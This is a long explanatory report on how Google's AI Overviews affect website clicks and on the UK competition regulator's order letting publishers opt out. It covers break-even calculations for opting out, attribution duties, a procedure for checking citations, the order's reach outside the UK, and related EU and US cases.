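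Pew's comparison could mislead because Google shows overviews more often for long queries and questions, which may attract fewer clicks anyway. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for this and for each person's habits. The experiment also suggests that this bias is small. When overviews were removed, searches that would have shown one got nearly as many clicks as searches that never triggered one.

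The Pew study has two other weaknesses. The researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some pages may have gained or lost an overview by then. They also looked for clicks on only the first three links in each overview, so the 1% figure may be slightly too low.

The search-software company Ahrefs has published a larger figure, 58% fewer clicks, but that is also a correlation, so the experiment is a better guide to what overviews cause. The decline may be levelling off. In *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), the marketing agency Seer Interactive reports that the fall in click-through rates slowed in January and February, based on 5.47 million tracked queries.

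### Google's objections

Google's Liz Reid has written that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic", as Digiday reported. Her claim is about total traffic. If AI answers lead people to search more, Google could send websites as many visitors as before even though each search produces fewer clicks.

Agarwal and Sen looked for this and found no sign of it. People with overviews made about 98 searches each over the two weeks, roughly the same as people without them. But two weeks is a short time to change a habit, especially for people who hadn't noticed anything different, so the experiment can't rule out slower growth. Digital Content Next, a trade body whose members include the New York Times and Condé Nast, surveyed 19 of its members and found that their traffic from Google search was falling year on year. That is evidence against Google's view for large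 publishers, though not for the web as a whole.

The experiment doesn't support Google's claim about higher-quality clicks either. In an article on their revised results, Agarwal and Sen report no difference between the groups in how long people spent on a site or how often they left it quickly.

### Why leaving doesn't bring the clicks back

The experiment removed the whole overview, but a website owner can only withdraw their own pages. Search Engine Land gives the example of the travel company Expedia. If it opted out, Google would show people planning holidays another company instead. Based on their own findings, Agarwal and Sen also doubt that an opt-out addresses the loss of traffic, since the AI answer stops people from clicking. Links inside overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks in their data, so a publisher gets few clicks from them even if it stays in, and would lose those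 by opting out.

Opting out is a collective-action problem because websites might all gain if they opted out together, but each does better by staying in. Suppose ten gardening sites of equal size share all the clicks from 100,000 searches, every search shows an overview, and Google can write an overview as long as one site stays in. At Pew's rates, the ten sites together receive 8,000 ordinary clicks and 1,000 clicks from the overviews. If the overviews disappear, they receive 15,000 ordinary clicks.

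| What the ten sites do | Clicks for each site that stays | Clicks for each site that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| All stay | 900 | – |
| One leaves | 911 | 800 |
| Nine leave | 1,800 | 800 |
| All leave, and the overviews disappear | – | 1,500 |

Each of the ten sites would get 1,500 clicks if they all left, compared with 900 if they all stayed. But each site gets more clicks by staying, whatever the others do. If the others stay, it gets 900 by staying and 800 by leaving, and if the others leave, it gets 1,800 by staying and 1,500 by leaving.

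Whether a joint exit could last depends on the number of sites. With fewer than seven, it could, because a site that returned to AI answers would lose more ordinary clicks than it gained from the overviews. A few publishers that dominate a narrow subject might therefore manage it. But most subjects have thousands of sites, and many of their owners will never open the opt-out setting.

Publishers would find it hard to opt out together. Because they are competitors, agreeing to do so might raise problems under competition law, and Google can pay the most important ones to stay. Some may already be unable to leave. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reported in July that new deals with Google prevented publishers from opting out.

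Google could still be hurt if many publishers opted out. Agarwal and Sen warn that AI answers might get worse if high-quality publishers widely withheld their work. That would give Google a reason to offer better terms.

### What happened when one site left

Measured results of opting out are available for only one small site. In *We Opted Out of Google AI Search*, Shepard (2026) describes excluding a search-marketing site for 28 days. The site had been getting 500 to 1,000 impressions a day in AI search features, and they fell to zero within an hour, much faster than Google's estimate of a few days. In Shepard's example search, the site still ranked first in the ordinary results but had lost its three links in the AI answer. After Shepard opted back in, the impressions returned almost as quickly.

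Google did not yet report clicks from AI answers, so Shepard compared the site's total search clicks with and without the opt-out. The comparison suggested that AI search features supplied about 21% of the site's search clicks, from 10% of its impressions. This estimate comes from total clicks, so it already accounts for people who found the site through its ordinary listing instead, and 21% is roughly the share of search clicks the site lost by opting out.

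Shepard also thinks the site's ordinary listings attracted about 2.3% more clicks while it appeared in AI answers, perhaps because people trust a name they see twice. Losing those extra clicks too would bring the total loss to 23%.

These percentages are based on few clicks. At 750 AI impressions a day and Shepard's estimated click-through rate of 0.9%, the site would have received about 190 clicks from AI answers in 28 days, out of roughly 840 from Google Search. If Shepard compared two periods of equal length and clicks varied only by chance, the loss could plausibly have been from 110 to 270 clicks, or 13% to 32% of the total. The extra 2.3% is about 15 clicks, too few to distinguish from chance.

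Even the low end would be a serious loss, but this site may be unusual. Shepard publishes advice on getting cited in AI answers and has optimised the site for them. Its estimated click-through rate from AI answers was more than double its overall rate. In the ten-site check described in the previous section, the AI rate was less than half the web search rate. A site like those ten would lose a much smaller share of its clicks.

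### A break-even calculation

A site owner can use Pew's click rates to work out how often opting out would have to remove the overview for her site to gain clicks. Suppose another 100,000 searches all show an overview, and her site gets 20% of the ordinary clicks and, because Google cites it often, 30% of the clicks inside overviews.

| What happens | Ordinary clicks | Clicks from overviews | Total |
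|---|---|---|---|
| The site stays | 1,600 | 300 | 1,900 |
| It leaves and the overviews remain | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |
| It leaves and the overviews disappear | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

If the site opts out, it is certain to lose 300 clicks. It gains 1,400 ordinary clicks if the overviews disappear from all the searches, and proportionately fewer if they disappear from only some. It breaks even if they disappear from about 21% of the searches (300 ÷ 1,400). If every overview stays, the site loses 16% of its clicks.

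The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Removing an overview returns the click rate to Pew's 15%.
- The site keeps its 20% share of ordinary clicks whatever happens.
- Nobody who would have clicked the site's link in the overview clicks its ordinary listing instead. If some do, the site loses fewer than 300 clicks and the break-even point falls.
- Every click is worth the same.
- Nobody uses AI Mode. A site that leaves AI Mode loses those clicks too, and removing overviews from the main results page does not bring them back.

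The answer depends most on the number of clicks on links inside overviews. Pew's 1% dates from March 2025, and Google has since made links in its AI answers more prominent. If the rate were 2% and nothing else changed, the site would lose 600 clicks by opting out, and the break-even point would double to 43%. At 5% it would lose 1,500, more than the 1,400 it could gain, so opting out would always reduce its clicks. The owner can now replace the guess of 300 with her own figure from Search Console.

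She still needs to know how often opting out would remove the overview, and she can estimate this roughly by testing one directory. Before excluding it, she could list 100 searches whose overviews cite its pages and 100 whose overviews cite only other sites. A few weeks after excluding it, she would repeat them all. If overviews have disappeared from eight of the first 100 searches and three of the second, opting out probably removed about 5% of the overviews that cited the directory's pages. That is well below 21%, although with only 100 searches in each group, the difference between the groups could be chance.

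### Four kinds of site

A news site will rarely reach the break-even point with routine stories, because many outlets report the same events. If opting out removed the overview from 2% of searches, the site in our example would gain 28 clicks and lose 300. It also risks losing its place in the Top Stories carousels that appear inside overviews. Similarweb, a web-traffic firm, found that the share of news searches in which nobody clicked a link rose from 56% to nearly 69% in the year after AI Overviews launched, the Columbia Journalism Review reported, and opting out does not reverse that rise. Opting out might do more for exclusive reporting, but only until other outlets write their own versions.

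A specialist reference site has the best case for opting out on traffic grounds. Suppose a site holds the only detailed records of old British vegetable varieties, and gets 50% of the ordinary clicks and 60% of the clicks inside overviews. It would give up 600 clicks and could regain up to 3,500, so it breaks even if opting out removes about 17% of the overviews. That is not much below 21%, but the site is far more likely to reach it because Google has few other pages to use. The case is weaker if hobbyists have copied the records onto forums and blogs, because Google can ground its answers in those instead.

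Being specialised is not enough for a site to benefit from opting out. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites two severe cases: the music site Stereogum, which blamed AI Overviews for losing 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D, which closed after its traffic fell by 90%. Opting out might not have helped either site, because many others cover music and travel.

Most shops should probably not opt out. A shop makes money when people buy, so it loses little if somebody reads its advice on Google and then orders its grass seed, though it may lose the sale if the AI answer recommends a competitor's seed. Visitors from AI answers may also be closer to buying. If each is worth twice as much as an ordinary visitor, the 300 lost clicks count as 600 and the break-even point rises to 43%. Products listed through Merchant Center can still appear after a shop opts out,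 which reduces the loss.

Shops also have to consider searches for their own names. Search Engine Journal reports that Ahrefs checked the names of 100 global brands each week in the US, and found AI Overviews for five of 98 on 1 July and 63 of 100 on 30 September. If a shop opts out, Google can't use the shop's own text in an overview about it, and has to rely on reviews, forums and perhaps competitors. Ahrefs did not measure clicks, and many people who search for a shop by name will go to its site anyway.

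For a paywalled publication, subscriptions matter more than visits. Suppose one in 500 visitors from AI answers subscribes, at £120 a year. The 300 clicks the publication gives up by opting out are then worth 0.6 of a subscription, or £72 in the first year. If AI answers reveal enough of its articles to put off even one subscriber, opting out makes more money than it loses, even if every AI overview still appears. This is most plausible for original analysis or data that readers can't get elsewhere, and less plausible for news that free sites also report. A paywalled publication could exclude the directories that hold its subscriber articles and leave its free ones in, so that new readers can still find it through AI answers.

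### Take-up so far

The evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that few large publishers had opted out by the autumn. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises remarks that Digiday collected around an event in London in October. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media, which owns the product-review site Trusted Reviews. He said publishers did not want to switch off a large part of their activity without knowing how much traffic it produced. He also expected the traffic figures to arrive shortly before Black Friday, when publishers would be reluctant to experiment.

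Other publishing staff were cautious for different reasons. Carly Steven, who runs ecommerce at the Daily Mail, said it still mattered to be "on the surfaces where users are". Josh Muncke of The Economist Group said his team had not tested the control and wanted to make structured decisions based on data.

Many publishers were waiting for click figures in October, so low take-up that month doesn't show that publishers had judged the opt-out worthless. Because Google released the figures in the middle of the Christmas shopping season, larger sites are unlikely to have careful results before spring 2027.

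## How AI answers must credit their sources, and how to check

Sites that stay in Google's AI answers rely on Google to credit their work properly, and paragraph 8 of the order covers how it must do so. According to the CMA's notice, Google must take "reasonable steps" to attribute publishers' content in AI search features clearly and accurately, and must give people a clear way to reach it. Google must also publish explanations of how it does this and how it ensures and measures "factuality", meaning whether its AI answers are true.

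Accurate attribution is different from factual accuracy. An AI Overview might say correctly that boiling water kills weeds but link to a page about making tea. It might also credit our gardening site accurately while repeating a mistake from the linked page.

Paragraph 8 is about the steps Google takes, so one bad link would not put it in breach. Google must also take account of "broader end-user experience, design aesthetics and source diversity", and each of these could justify a missing link. For example, a link after every sentence might make an answer hard to read on a phone. If the gardening site supplied four of five tips, Google might credit other sites for some of them to give readers more variety. But none of the three factors would excuse a link to the wrong page. In January the CMA said it expected to consult Ofcom, the communications regulator, when assessing how Google had weighed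 these factors, because Ofcom has duties concerning the range of media available in the UK.

The paragraph does not cover the Gemini assistant. The CMA expected competition from other assistants to push Google to credit sources in Gemini, but it did not expect the same in Search.

### What changed between the draft and the final order

| Subject | January draft | Final order and notes |
|---|---|---|
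| Standard of attribution | "Sufficient", covering both accuracy and prominence | Clear and accurate, with a clear means of reaching the content |
| Which sources to credit | Those that make a "significant contribution" to the answer | No test |
| Factuality | An explanation of Google's methods, with a reference to metrics | An explanation of Google's methods |
| Complaints about wrong credits | No dedicated process, but a question about letting publishers give reasons for withdrawing pages | Neither |

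Many respondents thought "sufficient" was too weak. The News Media Association, DMG Media, the BBC and the Financial Times were among those who wanted the CMA to require prominent attribution, set a minimum standard or give more direction. Publishers had already suggested designs. One wanted links in the text of the answer, so readers wouldn't have to tap an icon and look for the source in a panel. Another wanted its logo and a clickable headline to stand out more than the answer itself. They argued that people have little reason to click a faint link, and that readers who never notice a publisher's name won't visit its site directly later. The CMA accepted in January that less prominent links get fewer clicks.

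Google opposed any rule on attribution. It said it already had a strong incentive to credit publishers well, because unhappy publishers could leave, and that a rule would lead to disputes with publishers who simply preferred a different kind of link. It also argued that the draft would force it to show "dozens of potentially irrelevant or unreliable sources", and that this would make answers worse, reduce people's trust in the sources and might mean fewer clicks for publishers.

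Google's point about incentives holds for publishers it would struggle to replace, but Google loses little when a small gardening site opts out. Its point about clicks is plausible, though the published response contains no test of it. The point about clicks is also mainly an objection to crediting more sources, whereas many publishers wanted credits that are easier to notice, which Google could provide without adding links.

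The CMA kept a duty to credit sources but did not prescribe a design, because people can legitimately disagree about the best one and a fixed rule might hinder innovation. It replaced "sufficient" with more specific wording. Prominence does not appear in the final order or its notes, so a publisher who objects to a small link now has to argue that the link is unclear.

The CMA dropped the "significant contribution" test because the term was ambiguous and Google would find it technically difficult to identify which sources met it. Google had relied on its example of the discarded pages about London, Canada. That example is weak because few people would say that a discarded page contributed significantly. A harder case is when five gardening sites give the same advice and the model condenses it into one sentence, because the answer would probably be the same if any one site were left out.

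Without the test, it is unclear which pages Google has to credit. Paragraph 8 applies to content "in" AI search features, and Google could argue that a page it used only to check a fact is not in the answer. In its final notes, the CMA added that compliance would ensure "meaningful attribution". A publisher could cite that phrase if Google credited a minor source and left out the main one.

On factuality, Google told the CMA that its methods were a business secret, that rivals could copy them and that bad actors could use them to manipulate its systems. It offered to give the regulator an initial report after 12 months instead. The CMA removed the metrics from its notes, partly because AI answers can never be completely accurate and partly because other companies publish no figures to compare with Google's. It had also seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than similar services.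 These concerns about competition are reasonable, but a publisher deciding whether to stay in AI Overviews needs to know how often the overviews are wrong, regardless of how accurate ChatGPT is.

Publishers also wanted a way to get mistakes corrected. Iconic Media, a local news publisher, asked for a quick way to report them, and for a dashboard or alerts showing where its work appeared. Impress, Guardian Media Group and others wanted Google to be required to consider correction requests. The CMA resisted this in January and again in June. It thought complaints could come from a large part of Google's index, and that Google would struggle to reproduce many of the errors because its answers vary. It pointed out that publishers could withdraw the affected pages instead, but they will have no page-level control until March 2027.

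Publishers can currently report an inaccurate AI answer using the thumbs-down button below it, which offers "Not factually correct" as a reason. Google told the CMA that it receives hundreds of thousands of ratings a day worldwide on AI Overviews and AI Mode. It considers them in aggregate, so a publisher is unlikely to get a reply.

### What Google has changed

Google announced most of its recent changes to links before the order but after the CMA had published the draft.

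| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 6 May | Google announces five changes to links in AI answers |
| 27 May | Preferred Sources starts to reach AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| 3 June | The CMA imposes the order; Google says it will keep testing new link designs |
| 20 August | Google publishes instructions for a custom Preferred Sources button |
| By 24 November | Google publishes its explanation of attribution and factuality |
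| Early December | Google updates its guide to AI search features |

Budaraju (2026) announced Google's May changes in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*. They include more material from public discussions and a section called "explore new angles" at the end of many answers, according to PPC Land's *Google adds 5 outbound link features to AI Mode and AI Overviews* (2026). Google also began to label links to publications the searcher subscribes to. It said people in early tests were "significantly more likely" to click these links, but Search Engine Journal noted that Google gave no figures.

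On the day of the order, Google reported that it had already added more inline links, which sit within the text of an answer, and previews of the websites they lead to. These two changes are the most relevant to paragraph 8, because they can show readers which site supports which statement and help them reach that site.

Preferred Sources lets people choose websites to see more prominently. Google added it to AI answers a week before the order, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. The gardening site's owner can now put a button on her pages that invites readers to choose her site. Like the subscription labels, this mostly helps sites that already have loyal readers, and it doesn't make Google credit the right page.

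It is hard to tell how much of this the CMA prompted. Google had read the draft by May, but it may also have acted because it wants people to find its AI answers useful. The explanation Google published in November is much easier to connect to the order.

That document, Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, covers how Google chooses the pages it links to in AI Overviews and AI Mode, how it checks that answers and links are accurate, and what publishers can do if it misattributes their content. Schwartz (2026) reported on it in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* on 24 November, nine days before the deadline. On the day of the deadline, Montti (2026) covered changes to Google's guide for site owners in *Google Updates Guidance On AI SEO With More Actionable Advice*. The guide now links to the new document and advises owners to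 correct errors on their own pages so that AI answers represent them accurately.

The new document's subjects match the ones the CMA listed. Anyone judging whether its detail is adequate can compare it with the CMA's notes, under which Google should explain:

- how it identifies the content to credit;
- how it monitors the accuracy of its credits;
- how publishers can identify content that it has credited inaccurately;
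- how it ensures and measures factuality, and what it does about errors.

In its August guide for publishers, the CMA put the third point more strongly, saying Google must explain how publishers can "flag inaccurate or missing attribution". If Google leaves out commercially sensitive information, it must tell the CMA what it left out and why. It can't justify an omission merely by saying it has never disclosed the information before, or that publishers might opt out if they knew.

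### How accurately AI search tools cite sources

The most relevant evidence is the AI company Oumi's analysis of how AI Overviews answered questions from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short factual questions that OpenAI compiled to test language models. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reported in April 2026 that about nine in ten answers were correct. But more than half of the correct answers linked to pages that did not fully support them.

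Google rejected the analysis. It told The Deep View (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026) that SimpleQA contained wrong answers and did not reflect what people search for, and that Oumi had used one AI model to grade another. The objection about the questions is fair because OpenAI chose ones that its own models tended to get wrong, so ordinary searches may produce fewer errors. Using an AI grader could make the measured error rate too high or too low. Google has not had to publish its own figure for comparison because the CMA dropped that requirement.

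Studies of other products found serious problems too:

| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | Four AI search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat | Citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences; 74.5% of citations supported their sentence |
| Tow Center, March 2025 | 1,600 requests to eight AI search tools to identify a news article from an extract | More than 60% of answers were wrong |
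| Social Science Research Council, June 2025 | About 14,000 real conversations with AI models in search mode | Gemini gave no citation in 92% of its answers |

In the Stanford study, described in Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines*, people judged each sentence against the pages it cited. This is the best model for checking Google, though the products the study covered are now more than three years old. The Tow Center test, published as Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*, gave each tool an extract and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Few people search like that, so the test's error rate is a poor guide to how the tools handle everyday questions, but the test suggests that publishers can't rely on them to recognise their work.

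The 92% figure, from the Social Science Research Council's *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), is for Gemini models answering outside Google Search, where paragraph 8 does not apply. Some of those answers may not have needed a source, but the figure still gives some reason to doubt the CMA's view that competition would make Google credit sources well in its assistant.

None of these studies covers AI answers shown in the UK since 3 December. Publishers who want to know how Google credits sources in their subject will have to check for themselves.

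### A checking procedure

A useful check of how AI answers credit their sources needs a fixed list of queries, each run several times. Grossman (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found that AI Overviews were relatively inconsistent when the same query was run twice, and that small changes in wording also affected them.

1. Write down 20 queries before looking at any answers. The gardening site's owner might take 15 from subjects her pages cover and five that include the site's name. She should not replace a query because its answer turns out to be dull.
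2. Search by hand from a device in the UK, using the exact wording each time. Sign out of Google, because subscriptions and Preferred Sources may change which links appear.
3. Run each query on three different days. Record AI Overviews and AI Mode separately, since Google has said that they may use different models and show different links. Save a dated screenshot even when no AI answer appears.
4. Split each answer into claims that somebody could check. "Boiling water kills weeds in paving but may not kill the roots" contains two.
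5. Open the link attached to each claim and read the page. Mark the claim as fully supported, partly supported, unsupported or without a link. If it has several links, judge them together. Treat a dead link as no support, and don't give credit for a claim that happens to be true.
6. Record how visible the source is: named beside the claim, hidden behind an icon, or listed only at the end of the answer.
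7. Ask a second person to mark about a fifth of the claims without seeing the first person's marks. If they often disagree, the rules for "partly supported" need tightening.

The owner should also note any claim that closely follows her own page but credits another site or no site at all, since Search Console won't show these cases.

Suppose she checks AI Overviews first. Her 60 searches produce 45 overviews, which contain 180 claims:

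| | Source named beside claim | Link behind an icon | Link only at the end | No link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 54 | 56 | 16 | – | 126 |
| Partly supported | 6 | 10 | 2 | – | 18 |
| Unsupported | 2 | 5 | 2 | – | 9 |
| No link | – | – | – | 27 | 27 |
| Total | 62 | 71 | 20 | 27 | 180 |

The linked pages fully support 126 of the 180 claims, or 70%. If she leaves out the claims without links, the figure is 126 of 153, or 82%. The first figure is lower because it also counts missing credits, while the second measures only how reliable the existing links are. A publisher concerned about prominence should watch how many claims are both fully supported and credited to a source that readers can see without tapping, which here is only 54 of the 180, or 30%.

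These percentages are less precise than they would be with 180 independent claims, because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. The effective sample size is closer to 20, the number of queries. If the share of supported claims has a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points across queries, the 95% range around 70% runs from roughly 58% to 82%. If she repeats the check in three months and gets 75%, she can't conclude that Google has improved. She would learn more by comparing each query's new result with its earlier one.

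The order sets no pass mark, so neither 70% nor 82% shows whether Google is complying. A repeated mistake is better evidence than a low score. If AI Overviews keep crediting the magazine that republished her article, or keep attaching her name to advice she never gave, she should press the thumbs-down button and follow the steps in Google's document. She should then run the same queries again a few weeks later. If nothing has changed, the dated screenshots will support a complaint to the CMA.

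## The opt-out outside the United Kingdom

A complaint to the CMA about an AI answer is only useful if Google showed that answer to somebody in the UK. The legal text of the order, the CMA's *Publisher CR Notice*, applies paragraphs 3 to 8 only to AI output shown to people or organisations in the UK. Those paragraphs contain the duties to offer controls, provide figures and credit sources. The website can be based anywhere.

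### A French site in Leeds and a British site in Boston

The opt-out applies only while the searcher is in the United Kingdom, wherever that person lives. If a French cookery site opts out, Google must not ground an AI Overview in the site's pages when somebody in Leeds searches for a cassoulet recipe. The order does not affect the answer to the same search made in Lyon. Under the CMA's notes, Google can reasonably rely on the location reported by the searcher's device.

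If our British gardening site opts out, the order does not stop Google from using its page to answer somebody in Boston, Massachusetts, who asks how to clear weeds from a lawn. But Google still may not push the site down the ordinary results in Boston as a punishment for opting out, because the ban on penalties in paragraph 9 is not limited to UK output.

| | French site, searcher in Leeds | British site, searcher in Boston |
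|---|---|---|
| Keeping opted-out pages out of AI answers | Required | Google's choice |
| Figures on impressions and clicks | Required | Google's choice |
| Crediting the site if it stays in | Required | Google's choice |
| No punishment in ordinary results for opting out | Required | Required |
| Fair ranking rules, from 17 December | Apply | Don't apply |

The January draft was less clear because it put the UK limit in its definition of a publisher, which was someone who makes content available to people in the UK through Google. Google objected that this could cover its use of foreign publishers' content in answers to people abroad. The CMA agreed to clarify the scope and applied the limit to the output instead.

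The CMA protected foreign sites partly because, if only British sites could opt out, their visitors might go to foreign rivals that had no way of leaving AI answers. Giving every site the same option makes the competition fairer, but it may not help a British site that opts out much, since Google can still use any foreign rival that chooses to stay. The CMA also wanted one standard of attribution for all sources, and thought the rule would be workable because Google already monitors where its users are.

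### How the setting spread

On 3 June Google began releasing the setting to some UK site owners and said a global release would follow after testing. The setting took effect on 17 June, at first only for UK sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026).

By 9 July, American site owners were reporting the setting too. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* (2026) collected their posts, including one from somebody who had found it on "a handful of properties" but not all. Google finished the release to all websites worldwide on 31 August, according to a help page note quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026).

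"Worldwide" can refer to the websites or to the people searching, and how far Google went beyond the order depends on which is meant. The order required Google to offer the control to websites in every country by 3 December, because any of them might appear in an answer shown in the UK. Google did this three months early. The order did not require Google to make the setting work for searches made outside the UK.

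Google's help page indicates that the opt-out also works outside the United Kingdom. An excluded site gets no impressions or visits from AI search features, and Google makes no exception for any country. The one published test is consistent with this, since the site's AI impressions fell to zero.

The setting cannot remove a site from AI answers in one country only, which is a drawback for some British publishers. Suppose the gardening site gets 400 clicks a month from AI answers, 150 from the UK and 250 from the United States. If its owner opts out because of a concern about AI Overviews in the UK, she loses all 400, so she should check the country figures in Search Console before deciding. A publisher with British and American editions in different directories could exclude only the British one, but Google might then use the American edition to answer people in the UK.

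### What sites abroad can rely on

| Measure | Deadline for UK answers | Position elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out for whole sites and directories | 3 December 2026 | Available since 31 August |
| Impressions in AI search features | 3 December 2026 | Available since 31 August |
| Clicks and click-through rates | 3 December 2026 | Available since 1 December |
| A way to identify clicks from AI answers | 3 December 2026 | The label covers UK clicks only |
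| Opt-out for single pages | 3 March 2027 | No commitment in Google's announcement or help page |

Abu-Fadel reported that, as late as November, Google had not confirmed that publishers outside the UK would get click figures. When Google released the figures, Merca2's *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (2026) reported for Spanish readers that publishers everywhere would have them before the British deadline.

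For answers shown outside the UK, site owners mostly depend on what Google has published. Google's promises on ranking and the use of excluded pages are clear, and breaking them would damage its reputation and might violate local laws on misleading claims. But Google has not promised to keep the setting outside the UK. It could withdraw the setting there and still comply with paragraphs 3 to 8, as long as the setting worked for people in the UK.

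The ban on penalties may give foreign sites firmer protection. Paragraph 9 protects publishers who use the controls that the order requires, and a publisher can be based anywhere. Because Google built one switch for all countries, an American site that opts out uses the same control that protects it in the UK. It could argue that paragraph 9 forbids Google from punishing it in American search results. But the CMA wrote the paragraph with UK opt-outs in mind, and it may be reluctant to investigate a case about a site with almost no British readers.

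Google has not committed to page-level control worldwide in the announcement of 3 June or on the help page. By 3 March 2027, it must let a French newspaper withhold a single article from answers shown in the UK, but it could keep using that article in France. A worldwide release seems more likely than not, because Google has already extended the opt-out and the click figures beyond the UK. It is not certain, though, since Google has so far applied the label for AI clicks only where the order requires it.

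An owner outside the UK who relies on the opt-out should check the AI report by country every month or so. If impressions reappear in France but stay at zero in the UK, Google has probably changed how the setting works, or the setting has a fault. The owner could then use nosnippet instead.

### Why Google went further than it had to

Google has said little about why the opt-out applies to searchers outside the UK. In January, it warned about a fragmented Search and wrote that new controls should be "simple and scalable for website owners". A single switch for all countries fits that description. In June, it mentioned feedback from publishers and its work with "regulators like the UK's Competition and Markets Authority". Neither statement gives a direct reason, so any fuller explanation is inference.

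One likely reason is that a different system for each country would be harder to run. With a UK-only opt-out, Google would have to check every searcher's location before deciding which pages an answer could use. It would also have to explain to a site owner in Ohio why her site, though excluded in the UK, still appeared in AI answers in the United States. But Google could have done this, since it treats the UK differently with its UK-only click label. Owners refuse training through a separate control, Google-Extended, which Google already offered worldwide. The argument is stronger for training, because the same model can serve many countries and a UK-only refusal might require a separate model, but it doesn't explain the new switch.

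Pressure from the European Commission is probably a better explanation. The Commission opened a competition investigation into Google's use of online content for AI in December 2025, the month before Google first said it was exploring an opt-out. Publishers then complained too. An opt-out that worked only for people in the UK would have given Google nothing to show the Commission. By July the Commission was asking publishers about the opt-out, which Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) described as a proposal from Google. Google declined to comment for that article and referred Reuters to its June blog post.

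Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, wrote that Google had effectively turned one national regulator's requirement into a change across its search business. That describes the outcome well but does not establish the cause, because Google faced the British and European cases at the same time and could address both with a single control.

Google may also have lost very little by extending the opt-out. If most sites lose traffic by opting out, few will do so, and Google can say that the rest take part by choice. David Buttle, who founded the publisher coalition SPUR, told Digiday that he thinks Google wants to send publishers just enough visitors to keep them in its AI products voluntarily, without some other exchange of value. This is a critic's interpretation, but it fits the low take-up so far.

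### The European Commission's investigation

In its questionnaire, the Commission asked publishers whether they would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision. It also asked about Google's changes to the search box in May, which brought AI Overviews and AI Mode together. Reuters reported that the answers could determine the outcome of the case, and that Google could be fined if its proposal doesn't resolve the concerns about competition and unfair use of content.

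Google can comply with the UK order even if hardly anyone opts out, provided the control is effective and using it carries no penalty. The Commission seems to be asking whether the opt-out gives publishers a real choice. If publishers reply that they can't use it because they would lose too many visitors, low take-up becomes evidence against Google.

Publishers had to answer the questionnaire by 28 August, three days before Google finished releasing the setting and three months before it published click figures. Many were therefore predicting how they would use a control they had not tried. The Commission would get better answers if it asked again in 2027.

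Google launched its AI answers in France on 22 July, after the questionnaire went out and 40 days before every French site could use the opt-out. *Google AI Overview* (Burnod, 2026) reported that a coalition of French media publishers announced a complaint to the Commission on 30 October about the introduction of AI Overviews and AI Mode. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) named the groups as CPA, FNPS, GESTE, SEPM and SPIIL, and reported that they were adding evidence from the French launch to the existing investigation.

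That investigation was still open at the end of October. The Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its global annual revenue, or about €35 billion, but any fine would probably be much smaller. All of Google's EU antitrust fines over nearly two decades add up to a little over €10 billion, according to Reuters.

The CMA called its requirement a "world first" in its June press release. In its final decision, it cited the Commission's investigation as one of the foreign developments it would consider when reviewing the order. If the Commission forces Google to offer more in Europe, such as a separate switch for each AI feature, Google will find it harder to argue to the CMA that doing the same in the UK is too difficult.

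### The EU search decision that left AI Overviews out

The Commission has already ruled against Google Search in another case this year, under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for very large online platforms. It found that Google's parent company, Alphabet, favoured its own services in search results, and fined the company €460 million for doing so (*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026*, 2026). The finding covers nine services, from shopping and flights to a solitaire game, but not AI Overviews (Rijo, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, 2026).

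The Commission applied a test with three parts:

1. Google offers a service that is distinct from its search engine and appears in or beside the results.
2. Other companies offer similar services that also appear there.
3. Google treats its own service more favourably.

AI Overviews would be hard to fit into the first part. The Commission treated the solitaire game as distinct because people use it to play, not to find something on the web. It treated the sports results as distinct because Google takes them mainly from a small group of companies that license their data, without searching all websites. An AI Overview does search the open web and is meant to answer the query, so Google could argue that it is part of the search engine. That argument would be weaker if Google came to build its answers mainly from licensed material. As Rijo points out, the Commission's reasoning about the sports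 results could apply to anything that relies on licensed feeds.

A finding against AI Overviews under this rule would not necessarily help a site that wants to opt out of them, because the rule governs how Google ranks and displays its own services against those of competitors. The competition investigation covers whether Google may use a publisher's work at all.

### National complaints and American lawsuits

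Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026) reported on 11 August, less than three weeks after the French launch, that French daily newspapers had also complained to their national competition authority. They want more than an opt-out, and their trade association asked the authority to make Google pay for the content it uses in AI Overviews, according to *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026). The UK order does not require Google to pay, so a French ruling in the newspapers' favour would go further than the CMA has.

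In the United States, the education company Chegg sued Google in February 2025, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued in September 2025. Both filed in the federal court in Washington and argued that Google breaks competition law by making websites supply material for its AI answers as a condition of appearing in search. The CMA identified a similar tie, but an American court could award damages for past losses. The worldwide opt-out may help Google defend its present conduct in such cases, but it is less useful against claims about the period before it existed.

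## How publishers and the search industry responded, and the talks over payment

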